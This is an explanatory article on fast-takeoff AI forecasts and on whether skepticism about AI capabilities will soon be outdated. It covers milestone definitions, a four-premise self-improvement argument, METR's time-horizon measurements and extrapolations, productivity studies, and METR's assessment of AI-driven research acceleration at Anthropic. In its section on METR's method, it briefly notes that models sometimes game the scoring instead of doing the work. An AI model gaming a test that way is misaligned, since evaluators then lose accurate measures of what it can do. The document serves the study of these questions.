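# Fast-takeoff forecasts and the claim that skepticism about AI capabilities will soon be obsolete

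## What the forecasts claim and which skepticism they are aimed at

A fast-takeoff forecast is a prediction that AI systems will soon do AI research themselves, and that progress will then speed up so sharply that they far exceed human ability within about a year or two. The speedup would come from recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which then do more of that research. People who make such forecasts often also predict that the next few years of progress will end doubts about what AI can do.

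One such forecast, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), drew wide attention in November 2026. Writing on behalf of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, Lifland and colleagues expected an AI able to replace a company's whole research staff to arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. They gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to do all white-collar work would exist before 2028. Their largest single source was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, an outside evaluator, estimated that Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

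Tadepalli (2026) replied twelve days later in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, subtitled "people are updating too quickly". Tadepalli had earlier written an explainer that largely confirmed METR's findings, and did not deny that AI was speeding up AI research. Tadepalli's narrower objection was that a faster research laboratory is evidence about the automation of research, but not about whether an AI that excels at research will soon excel at everything else. This position fits neither side of a debate between believers in AI and people who call it fancy autocomplete.

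### Timelines, takeoffs and milestones

A timeline is a forecast of when AI reaches a stated milestone. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from automating AI research to far exceeding human ability. Takeoff can be fast even if the milestone is not especially soon. In the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), the forecaster Eli Lifland put the median date for automated programming in mid-2032, but gave a 30% chance that superintelligence would follow within a year and a 60% chance within three. The group's model links early arrival with fast takeoff. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher in the same group, was not sure this link was right, because if automation comes late, vast amounts of computing power will have accumulated by then, which might make takeoff faster.

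The same evidence can also support the two claims to different degrees. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) took METR's findings as strong evidence that full automation of AI research was near, but only moderate evidence that progress would keep accelerating afterwards.

"Timeline" can refer to the timing of different events. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, lists half a dozen, from the first system with some particular ability to the point after which human decisions no longer matter. The AI Futures Project addresses this ambiguity by defining its milestones as tests, three of which recur throughout the debate.

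*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) defines an Automated Coder (AC) as an AI so useful that a leading AI company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI for programming. To pass the formal test, the system would have to replace all the human programmers at a present-day AI company and keep the work going as fast as it would with human programmers and no AI, while using no more than 5% of the company's computing power.

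A Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) must pass that test and also have what the forecasters call research taste, which is skill at setting research directions, choosing experiments and learning from the results. Using 1% of the company's computing power, it must match the taste of a research staff whose members are all as good as the company's best person. This roughly means that a company would rather rely on such AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI.

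Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) is better than top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. To qualify, a system given a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare must be able to fully automate 95% of remote-work jobs in the United States, including those outside the AI industry. It need not do all of these jobs at once, but it must be able to do any tenth of them simultaneously using half of the country's AI computing power.

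No company will run these tests, because doing so would mean, for example, dismissing a thousand engineers to find out whether AI has reached the AC threshold. Observers will always have to infer the dates from indirect measures such as benchmark scores, staff surveys and the pace of new releases, and two careful observers could disagree for months about whether a milestone has been reached.

### The argument in four premises

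Without its dates, the fast-takeoff argument runs as follows.

1. **Current trends lead to automated programming.** Forecasters track the time horizon, the length of task (measured by how long a skilled human needs) that a model completes with a stated success rate. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, cites METR's measurements for software tasks at a 50% success rate: the horizon has doubled roughly every seven months since 2019, and every three to four months since 2024. Extend the line far enough and it reaches the AC.
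2. **Automation extends from programming to research.** Systems that can write and run any experiment also learn to judge which experiments are worth running, and so become SARs.
3. **Automated research speeds progress up by more than rising difficulty and scarce inputs slow it down.** Each generation of AI researchers produces a better one, and the gains outrun the obstacles.
4. **The gains carry over to other work.** AI that excels at AI research soon becomes, or soon builds, AI that excels at law, engineering, biology and the rest, which is TED-AI.

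The conclusion depends on all four premises. Someone who gives each premise an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, should give the conclusion about a 41% chance (0.8⁴). At 90% each, the figure is about 66%. Two people can therefore look at the same trends, differ only mildly on each premise, and still disagree about whether the conclusion is more likely than not.

Most of the theoretical dispute concerns premise 3. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest recent statement of it. Its authors include the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, as well as staff of OpenAI and Anthropic. The leading companies employ thousands of researchers. Chan, Winter and colleagues calculate that once AI reaches expert level at running costs like today's, a single developer's computing power could sustain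 the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers. Better software can be used for further research without waiting for a new chip factory, so each round of improvement could quickly lead to the next.

Chan and colleagues also describe frictions that could slow the loop. Ideas get harder to find as the easy ones run out. Experiments need computing power and training needs data, and neither may grow fast enough. Some tasks may resist automation and hold up everything that depends on them. Some processes also take time, such as a large training run, which can last three months or more. They conclude that the loop could overcome these frictions, but they call the evidence mixed and in places indirect, and they report no direct evidence on time-consuming processes. Headlines can easily omit this uncertainty. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, writes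 that simple extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year "if acceleration compounds", and premise 3 is the claim that it does.

Premise 4 gets less attention than it deserves. AI research is unusually convenient for a machine to learn, because an AI agent can change some code, run it and see whether the result improved. Chan and colleagues point out that progress in biology may have to rely on feedback that is slower, noisier or more expensive. Tadepalli singles out premise 4 as the crux, and METR's investigation did not look at it.

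### Where the argument comes from

The core of the argument dates from *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), in which the statistician I. J. Good imagined a machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build such a machine in the twentieth century.

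Good began with a machine that was already better than humans at everything, which builds premise 4 into the definition, and he supported premise 3 only with the word "unquestionably". Present-day forecasters begin with a machine that is good at programming. This starting point is much nearer and more believable, but it leaves them with two further steps to defend.

In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993), a mathematician and science fiction writer, extrapolated the steady improvement of computer hardware and wrote of superhuman intelligence: "I'll be surprised if this event occurs before 2005 or after 2030." That window is still open. The essay also contains an early form of the idea that skepticism about AI will become obsolete. Vinge thought critics of machine intelligence would get good press for a while, because there would be little to show them until hardware matched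 the brain. He also wrote that if he was wrong, hardware progress would start to level off in the early 2000s, because nobody could automate the increasingly complex work of designing chips.

In late 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated at length on the blog Overcoming Bias whether a generally intelligent AI could improve its own abilities very quickly, an event they nicknamed "foom". Yudkowsky thought a single system might go from roughly human ability to overwhelming superiority in weeks or even hours. Hanson expected machines to match people eventually but thought such a sudden, local jump unlikely. They were debating premise 3 when premises 1 and 2 were pure speculation. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the exchange and includes a 2013 technical report by Yudkowsky, which starts from Good's paragraph and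 treats the rate of return on reinvested intelligence as an open problem.

Two later works brought the argument to a wide public. *Situational Awareness*, an essay series published in June 2024 by Leopold Aschenbrenner, formerly of OpenAI, extrapolated growth in computing power and algorithms to human-level AI around 2027 and automated research soon after. *AI 2027*, published by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues on 3 April 2025, is a month-by-month story in which a fictional company called OpenBrain automates programming early in 2027 and reaches superintelligence about a year later. It draws on some 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people, and it has two endings, one in which the race with China continues and one in which the company slows down.

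The title *AI 2027* refers to the year the team considered most likely, though readers have often taken it as a flat prediction. The team's medians, the dates by which they thought the odds reached 50%, were somewhat later. Both can hold because a forecaster might give 2027 a 20% chance, more than any other year, and still put most of the probability on later years. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland added that the team tried to get the large features right and filled in many details that they knew were individually unlikely. It is therefore fair to judge the scenario by the speed and order of its milestones, but not by its invented plot.

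### Three skeptical claims

People call both "AI can't do that" and "AI won't change things that fast" skepticism, but the evidence for or against each is very different. It helps to separate three claims.

Some skeptics say that today's models cannot do X, often based on their own work. *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) opens with an example. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel had published an essay predicting superintelligence by 2030, and a reader who used AI daily in a job objected that "this is not what I am seeing at all". If the claim is that models cannot do X at all, one existing model that does X refutes it. If the claim is that they cannot do X reliably, testing it requires a success rate over many ordinary cases. Such claims go out of date quickly, but they weaken fast-takeoff forecasts less than either side tends to assume. Patel, for example, had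 argued for a year and a half that current models are less productive because they lack certain learning abilities, and he still expected superintelligence by 2030.

*The present approach will never do X.* This is a claim about the method, usually deep learning, which trains large neural networks on data. Kokotajlo had little patience with it in the AI Futures Project post and compared the supposed barriers to deep learning with the walls that Godzilla knocks down, but named two limits that seemed plausible, learning continuously on the job and learning from as little data as people need. A system that did X using the same method would refute the claim. But developers keep adding ingredients, and a skeptic can always say afterwards that the latest one made it a different approach. The claim can therefore be refuted only if its author says beforehand what counts as the present approach. No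 number of failures would prove that the approach will never do X.

A more radical form of skepticism is that forecasts of self-improving AI have no basis. The philosopher Anandi Hattiangadi argues that nobody can specify the operations by which a machine would build something smarter than us, since anyone who could would have built it already. Häggström (2026), in *Against radical skepticism about future technologies*, replies that this argument proves too much. The reply is good because inventors of any technology don't know every step until they succeed, yet people have forecast some technologies correctly. Hattiangadi's point still counts somewhat against forecasts that give narrow dates.

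Some skeptics argue that models may do X, but research and society will change slowly. Williams defends a form of this view, which he calls "responsible AI scepticism", and counts the psychologist Steven Pinker and the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan among those who hold it. They accept that capabilities are progressing rapidly and see nothing in human thought that machines could not in principle reproduce, but they doubt that change will be as fast or as large as forecast. Williams concedes that the best arguments for this view leave the forecasters right about the direction of change, and that none of them rules out the forecasters being right about its speed as well.

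To refute the claim about pace, observers would need to measure a rate of progress, not point to a single achievement. For research, capabilities would have to improve several times faster than before for a year or more, while computing power grew no faster than it used to and the speed-up itself kept increasing. One doubling of the pace would not be enough, because a feedback loop that is about to fade also gives an early boost. For society, the evidence would have to come from outside the AI companies, in unprecedented rates of economic growth or technological development.

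The claim about pace can thus be true even if the other two are false. If an AC arrives next year and a SAR soon after, both built by present methods, then premises 1 and 2 will be true, and everyone who said that models could not program or do research, now or ever, will have been wrong. Premise 3 will still be open, because if half the time in a research project is spent waiting for experiments to finish, researchers who think infinitely fast will complete it only twice as fast. Even if premise 3 is true, premise 4 could be false because there is too little data from other fields. All four premises together would still not be enough to transform society because, as Chan and colleagues concede, superhuman AI would have to wait for physical experiments, supply chains and regulators.

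The claim about pace can still be tested against evidence, and some versions of it may already be wrong. In an earlier version of the same post, Davidson argued that AI labor had already roughly doubled the speed of progress at Anthropic without running into a shortage of computing power. That would rule out the strictest bottleneck views that some economists hold, though not a bottleneck that appears later. But Tadepalli thinks that Anthropic very probably gave its researchers more computing power for experiments at the same time, and that this mattered about as much as the AI labor did. If so, the strict view has not yet been properly tested.

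## Projecting the date of automated programming from task length

The premise that current trends lead to automated programming rests mainly on METR's time horizons, which express a model's ability in hours of human work. Forecasters can plot these horizons against release dates and extend the line to the number of hours they guess would amount to an Automated Coder. The projected date is only as reliable as the measured horizons and that guess.

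### How METR measures a time horizon

The method comes from *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa and colleagues, 2025). METR has since applied it to many new models and posts the results on a page it updates, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

METR starts with a set of self-contained tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, whose solutions a computer can check. To measure a task's length, METR pays skilled professionals, with about five years of experience on average, to do it as fast as they can with the same instructions as the models. The task's length is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts. For some tasks METR has no reliable timings and uses expert estimates.

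METR then gives a model some tools, runs it six times on every task and looks for runs in which the model gamed the scoring instead of doing the work. Success becomes rarer as tasks get longer, and METR fits a logistic curve to this decline. If t is the time a human needs, the curve is

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b),

where h is the 50% horizon and b sets how steeply success falls. At t = h the formula gives one half. The 80% horizon is the point where (t/h)^b equals one quarter. If b is 1, for instance, a model with a 50% horizon of 12 hours has an 80% horizon of 3 hours.

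A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people about two hours, which models usually finish several times faster. The 50% success rate at that length is an average across tasks. When METR put GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes, the model always succeeded on about a third of the tasks between 90 minutes and 3 hours long, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

The table shows how the 50% horizon has grown. The figures up to Claude Opus 4.5 come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which introduced a larger suite of 228 tasks in January. The last figure comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) by Cotra, who works at METR.

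| Model | 50% horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | 32 to 106 minutes |
| o3 | 2 hours | 74 to 201 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

METR estimates the doubling time by fitting a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon against the release date. The estimate depends heavily on the start date of the data. METR found that the horizon has doubled every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, had used the older task suite to estimate a doubling time of 185 days for 2024 and 135 days for the first part of 2025.

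METR published its latest results on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that models including GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the length of task models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

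### Counting the doublings

If the trend stays exponential, the time until a model reaches a target horizon is the doubling time multiplied by the number of doublings, which is log₂(target ÷ current horizon). If the 80% horizon was 3 hours in April 2026 and an AC needs an 80% horizon of one work-year, or 2,000 hours, the target is 667 times the current horizon, or about 9.4 doublings away. A target of three work-years is about 11 doublings away.

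| Target horizon | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 5.5 months |
|---|---|---|
| One work-year (9.4 doublings) | mid-2029 | summer 2030 |
| Three work-years (11 doublings) | end of 2029 | spring 2031 |

The earliest and latest dates are 23 months apart. Forecasters disagree by this much, and some change their own estimates by as much. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and the task length required for an AC from three years to one. He changed the doubling time because of new measurements, and the required length because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him. Lifland settled on a doubling time of 4.5 months. In this example, Kokotajlo's shorter doubling time moves the date by 14 to 16 months, and his lower requirement moves it by 6 to 9. His actual median after these changes was mid-2028, earlier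 than any date in the table, partly because the group's model lets progress speed up. Lifland's median was mid-2030.

The choice of success rate is another judgment call. If the November figure of a work week is a 50% horizon, a work-year at 50% is only 5.6 doublings away. At 3.6 months per doubling, AI would reach it 20 months later, in summer 2028. Nobody has shown whether a company could dismiss its programmers if the AI failed at half of its year-long projects, or at a fifth of them.

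### If each doubling comes faster

Doublings of task length may not be equally hard, even though they are equal steps on a logarithmic chart. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed METR's data without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. For AI, difficulty was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Some of the rapid growth after GPT-4 may therefore come from models crossing this easy range. This does not explain the growth since then. Claude Opus 4.5 came out nine months after Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a horizon more than five times as long, which is a doubling every 3.7 months, and all of that growth was above the easy range.

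Many forecasters expect the horizon to grow superexponentially, with each doubling taking less time than the one before. One reason is that long tasks require many of the same skills. An AI that can plan a one-year project, notice its own mistakes and recover from them may need to learn little more to handle a two-year project. Also, if AI eventually matches people on projects of any length, its horizon will be infinite, which an exponential trend can't reach in a finite time.

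If each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, the projected dates move much earlier. When the first doubling takes d months, n doublings take d × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) ÷ 0.1 months. With a first doubling of 4 months, the work-year target moves from mid-2029 to May 2028. With 5.5 months and the three-year target, the date moves from spring 2031 to June 2029. Strangely, the 4-month version also gives an infinite horizon after 40 months, in August 2029.

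*A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (titotal, 2025) mainly criticizes a curve of this kind. In the model behind *AI 2027*, Lifland had put the chance of superexponential growth at 45% even before counting any help from AI researchers. The pseudonymous blogger titotal found the curve poorly justified and also objected that the forecast barely depended on how long a task AI could do at the start. The formula above shows how this can happen. Starting from a horizon of 3 seconds instead of 3 hours adds almost 12 doublings, which would take nearly four years at a steady 4 months each. If doubling times shrink, they add less than eleven months. Lifland at first disputed the objection, then agreed that the model behaved unreasonably when the starting horizon was very low. *The practical value of flawed models* describes how its writer, experimenting with the code before the critique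 appeared, had also doubted the curve and set the probability of superexponential growth to about zero because it looked suspicious.

The critic titotal also asked whether the team had been circulating a false graph. A chart illustrating the forecast showed a curve that did not match the model's, and the team acknowledged the error. The AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* conceded "a few outright errors" but rejected most of the criticisms and denied that the model was bad. It argued that a flawed model combined with intuition beats intuition alone. With Lifland's parameters, fixing the problems found by titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, moved the model's median date for a "superhuman coder", a milestone somewhat stronger than an AC, from August 2027 to November 2029. The reply is right that a flawed model can still be useful, and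 publishing this one allowed outsiders to find the mistakes. But the 27-month shift is larger than the whole spread in the table of dates above, so the original median deserved much less trust than its precision suggested.

The shape of the curve is still disputed. One reader pointed out that in the successor model, changing only the parameter that makes doublings shorter or longer could move the AC from 2028 to 2049. METR found that an exponential fitted past data much better than a hyperbolic curve, which also reaches infinity at a finite date, but that test covered only models released up to March 2025 and does not settle the matter. *METR Time Horizons*, a post written after the January update, puts the current pace of growth at about tenfold a year and expects it to drop in 2026 or 2027, because developers cannot keep expanding reinforcement learning, which trains models by trial and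 error, as rapidly as they have been once it takes up a sizable part of their computing budget. There is no sign of this slowdown yet, since tenfold a year is one doubling every 3.6 months, the same pace that Faisal reports for November.

### Where the method breaks down

METR's suite contained few tasks long enough to challenge the best models. Of the 228 tasks in the January version, 31 take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of those. Claude Opus 4.6 could do most of the suite, which is why its interval runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra did not take the 12-hour estimate literally. The top of that interval is 12 times the bottom, or 3.6 doublings, so uncertainty about where the trend stands today amounts to about 15 months at 4 months per doubling. In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its page and warned that measurements above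 16 hours were unreliable. The longer tasks in the November update should help, though according to that update's full title, the relevant capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

The choice of tasks also affects the trend. When METR moved to the January suite, GPT-5's horizon rose by 55% and the horizon of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. The doubling time since 2023 dropped from 165 days to 131, although most of the models and tasks were the same. Over 9.4 doublings, that difference adds up to nearly eleven months.

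Errors in the human timings seem to affect the trend less. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis in several ways to allow for failed human attempts and uncertain timings, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. The horizons themselves were less certain. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time is more stable because an error that multiplies every timing by the same factor shifts the whole trend line without changing its slope. An error that grows with task length would change the slope, but ErnestScribbler could not rule one out. For example, if METR gave its hardest tasks to its best people, those tasks would look too short.

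A harder problem is that the tasks are tidier than real work. METR rejects the claim that its results show AI may soon replace much of the world's office work, which people often imply when they share what Transformer's *Against the METR graph* calls "the METR graph." METR's human timings describe someone new to the project, such as a freelancer, and an employee who knows the code may need far less time. Real work also involves dealing with other people and pursuing goals that no program can score. AI agents did worse on messier tasks, and their performance dropped substantially when METR judged the work as a whole instead of running automatic checks. The recent speed-up may have the same limits. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found faster progress mainly in programming and mathematics, where developers can use reinforcement learning because correct answers are easy to verify.

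METR's November update included some tasks that call for judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models designed new tests for AI systems and that METR's staff considered none of the tests useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These failures matter more for automating research than for automating programming, but programmers also have to decide what is worth building.

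Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, tried to measure the gap between tidy tasks and real work using data that OpenAI and Google had released about AI use inside their companies. At an 80% success rate, METR's trend implied horizons for the same models that were 33 times as long as the one inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as the one inside Google. The comparison is rough, because Naam inferred the METR figures from an index of benchmark scores, and some of the internal tasks may have been impossible for anyone. If the OpenAI factor is accurate and stays constant, progress on real work trails the benchmark by about five doublings, or 20 months at 4 months each. Naam reports that the gap is growing, in which case the benchmark's doubling time is also the wrong one to extrapolate.

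Better tests might solve all of these problems, but they will not show which time horizon corresponds to an AC. An AC has to replace a company's programmers at the same pace and within a limited computing budget, and a time horizon measures neither speed nor cost. A fairly short horizon might be enough, because companies already divide big projects into pieces that take a person days or weeks. Even the longest horizon might not be enough if programmers contribute knowledge of the project that self-contained tasks leave out. Lifland and colleagues concede in their August 2026 update that it is unclear whether any finite horizon corresponds to an AC.

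### Extrapolating uplift or revenue instead

That update therefore added two other ways to estimate the date. The forecasters prefer the one based on labor uplift, which is how many times faster programmers at the leading companies work because they use AI. An uplift of 1 means AI makes no difference, so the forecasters subtract 1 to isolate AI's contribution and assume that the remainder grows exponentially. The time to an AC is then the remainder's doubling time multiplied by log₂((uplift at AC − 1) ÷ (uplift today − 1)).

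Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2 today, a doubling time of 5 months and an uplift of 20 at the AC milestone. The quantity that doubles is uplift minus 1, so it has to grow from 1 to 19. That takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which puts the milestone in May 2028. A major advantage of this method is that the date depends much less on the end point. The group's full model puts uplift at the milestone at 32, which would delay the date by less than four months.

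The starting point is uncertain. Lifland and colleagues mention evidence for a present uplift from 1.04, which Kokotajlo treats as roughly a lower bound, to 4, the average in a survey of Anthropic's staff. With Kokotajlo's other numbers, an uplift of 4 gives an AC in September 2027 and an uplift of 1.04 gives spring 2030. The growth rate is also uncertain. The uplift reported in Anthropic's surveys rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, which implies a doubling time of about two months. But the earlier figure was a median among 30 heavy users of the company's coding tool and the later one was a geometric mean, so the two are hard to compare. The forecasters lengthened the estimate to about 3.5 months because the newer model, Claude Mythos Preview, was above Anthropic's usual trend, and Kokotajlo chose 5 months partly out of respect for colleagues who thought growth was slower. The doubling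 time from the surveys is too short if employees exaggerate the uplift more as they grow more enthusiastic, but exaggerating by a constant proportion would not affect it.

The other new anchor is the annual revenue of the leading AI developer. So far revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks and has lately been rising by about 15 points a year. The forecasters extend this relationship and guess how much revenue a company would have when it first achieved an AC. In the discussion under the April update, someone suggested watching for when AI coding revenue is about to exceed the combined income of all software engineers. Revenue is informative because customers pay for useful work rather than benchmark scores, but it also depends on prices, profit margins and how much computing power a company reserves for customers. The AI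 Futures Project expects revenue growth to slow, with a median forecast of five- to sevenfold growth a year. At sixfold growth, guessing the required revenue wrong by a factor of ten would shift the date by 15 months.

In the full model, all three anchors set how much effective compute (computing power multiplied by the gains from better algorithms) an AC requires. They gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo slightly more confident. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same three people chose the parameters for every method, and each method includes at least one number that nobody has measured. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that its members may have unconsciously picked values that confirmed their existing views. They tried not to look at the results while choosing, but Lifland saw the output of the simple uplift model before setting the uplift parameters.

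## Measuring how much AI already speeds up AI research

In early 2025 METR ran a trial in which AI made experienced programmers slower. Sixteen open-source developers listed tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly allowed or forbade AI for each task. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%), but the developers believed AI had made them about 20% faster.

That result is for tools that are now long out of date. In February, METR (2026) reported results from a second trial, which began in August 2025 with newer tools and 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial. For those ten, tasks took 18% less time with AI (from 38% less to 9% more). For the new recruits, they took 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more). METR considers these figures unreliable and thinks they probably understate the speedup, because the people and tasks that gain most from AI had dropped out.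 Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting work that would take two hours with AI and twenty without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, and developers who ran several AI agents at once could not easily say how long each task had taken.

Surveys are easier to run, but they depend on people's impressions. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers how much AI helped them. The median worker reported working three times as fast, but the median estimates of how much AI increased the value of their work were only 1.4 to 2 times. The gap arises because people use AI for things they would otherwise have skipped. For example, a researcher might build an interactive dashboard in an hour instead of a week, which is a large speedup but adds little value.

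Even the answers about value may be too high. Respondents recalled a 1.3-fold gain for March 2025, when other developers in METR's first trial were working more slowly with AI. METR's employees, who knew about that trial, reported smaller gains than any other group. METR also examined seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions about value. It could inspect the public output of two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains.

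Anthropic's surveys of its own staff share these problems. METR (2026) reviewed the company's February risk report and found that the survey in it provided little evidence about risk, partly because of its sample size and how Anthropic framed the questions. The later survey with an average answer of 4 had more respondents, but Anthropic did not explain what "productivity" meant. By October 2026, staff were answering informal Slack polls with emoji reactions, and on average they said the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026).

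### From faster workers to faster progress

Even a perfect measurement of how much faster people work would not show how much faster AI improves. Ryan Greenblatt's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, from Redwood Research, offers a simple model for converting the first speedup into the second.

The model needs a strict definition of labor uplift. An uplift of 4 means that AI helps the company as much as if its staff, without AI, did everything four times as fast, including thinking, writing and sitting in meetings. The uplift may be lower than 4 even if last week's work would have taken four weeks without AI, because people without AI would have chosen different work. An uplift of 4 is also worth much more than four times as many employees, because extra people have to coordinate.

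Researchers test their ideas by running experiments, so faster researchers spend more of their time waiting for computers. Greenblatt estimates the speed of software research as

L^0.55 × C^0.45,

where L is labor uplift and C is the computing power available for experiments, relative to its normal trend. If C stays at 1, an uplift of 4 makes software research 2.1 times as fast.

Better software accounts for only about two thirds of AI progress in this model. The other third comes from larger training runs, which faster researchers do not enlarge. The progress multiplier is therefore

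2/3 × L^0.55 × C^0.45 + 1/3,

or about 1.75 for an uplift of 4. Progress doubles at an uplift of 5.3. Greenblatt is unsure of the exponents and finds anything from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible for labor. Across that range, an uplift of 4 gives a progress multiplier between 1.3 and 2.1.

Greenblatt wrote the post in response to Claude Mythos Preview's safety documentation, released in April 2026. He guessed that Anthropic's actual uplift at the time was about 1.55, which would speed up progress by only 18%. Anthropic thought that doubling the pace of progress would take roughly ten times the uplift it observed, or about 40 using the survey's figure of 4. Greenblatt replied that an uplift of 40 would far more than double the pace.

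Code output provides an estimate that does not rely on people's opinions of their own productivity. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company produced eight times as much code per engineer per day in the second quarter of 2026 as before 2025, and says this almost certainly overstates the true gain. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher whose colleagues do not all agree with the analysis, used a standard economic model to estimate what this figure implies for research. If researchers used to spend half their time on code, and AI helps with nothing else, their uplift is the square root of 8, or about 2.8.

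The estimated uplift barely depends on whether extra code can make up for a lack of other work. If it mostly can't, researchers spend less time coding and more on other research, so AI must have made each hour of coding about 23 times as productive to yield eight times the code. The uplift is then 2.75. If code is a good substitute, researchers code almost all day, so making each hour about four times as productive is enough, and the uplift is 3.07.

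Longer code is a more serious problem for the estimate. In METR's first trial, developers wrote perhaps 1.8 times as many lines per task when they could use AI. A correction of that size lowers the uplift to about 2. Kwa estimates roughly 2.5, which corresponds to a progress multiplier of 1.4 in Greenblatt's model.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

For its November 2026 assessment, METR worked in the opposite direction. It measured how fast Anthropic's models were improving and then tried to judge how much of the change was due to AI. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no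 payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. It did not itself test any unreleased models.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The index uses a method from exam scoring to estimate each benchmark's difficulty and each model's ability together, so models that took different tests can be compared on one scale. Anthropic's version covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, according to the technical notes in *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. Analysts look for acceleration by fitting one straight line to the earlier scores and another to the later ones, then comparing the slopes.

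METR found that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, but it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR varied other choices in the analysis, such as the assumed distribution of task difficulty, it got estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

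The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. It also warned that Anthropic may have had an unusually slow period before late 2025, which would exaggerate the later speed-up. Most of the team still concluded that progress on well-specified tasks was about twice as fast, partly because of evidence they could not publish. They said a true figure near 1.3 or 3 would not surprise them.

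METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It thought factors other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025, but guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the extra speed by October 2026. Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now tried far more ideas. Another said hiring was probably the biggest factor. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, although researchers reported "signs of life".

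Outsiders can't check the 80% figure because METR had to withhold some of the evidence, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details about bottlenecks. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check, but argued that the details could show other companies how to go faster. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety. METR had not yet reached any conclusion about that division. One member of METR's team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work.

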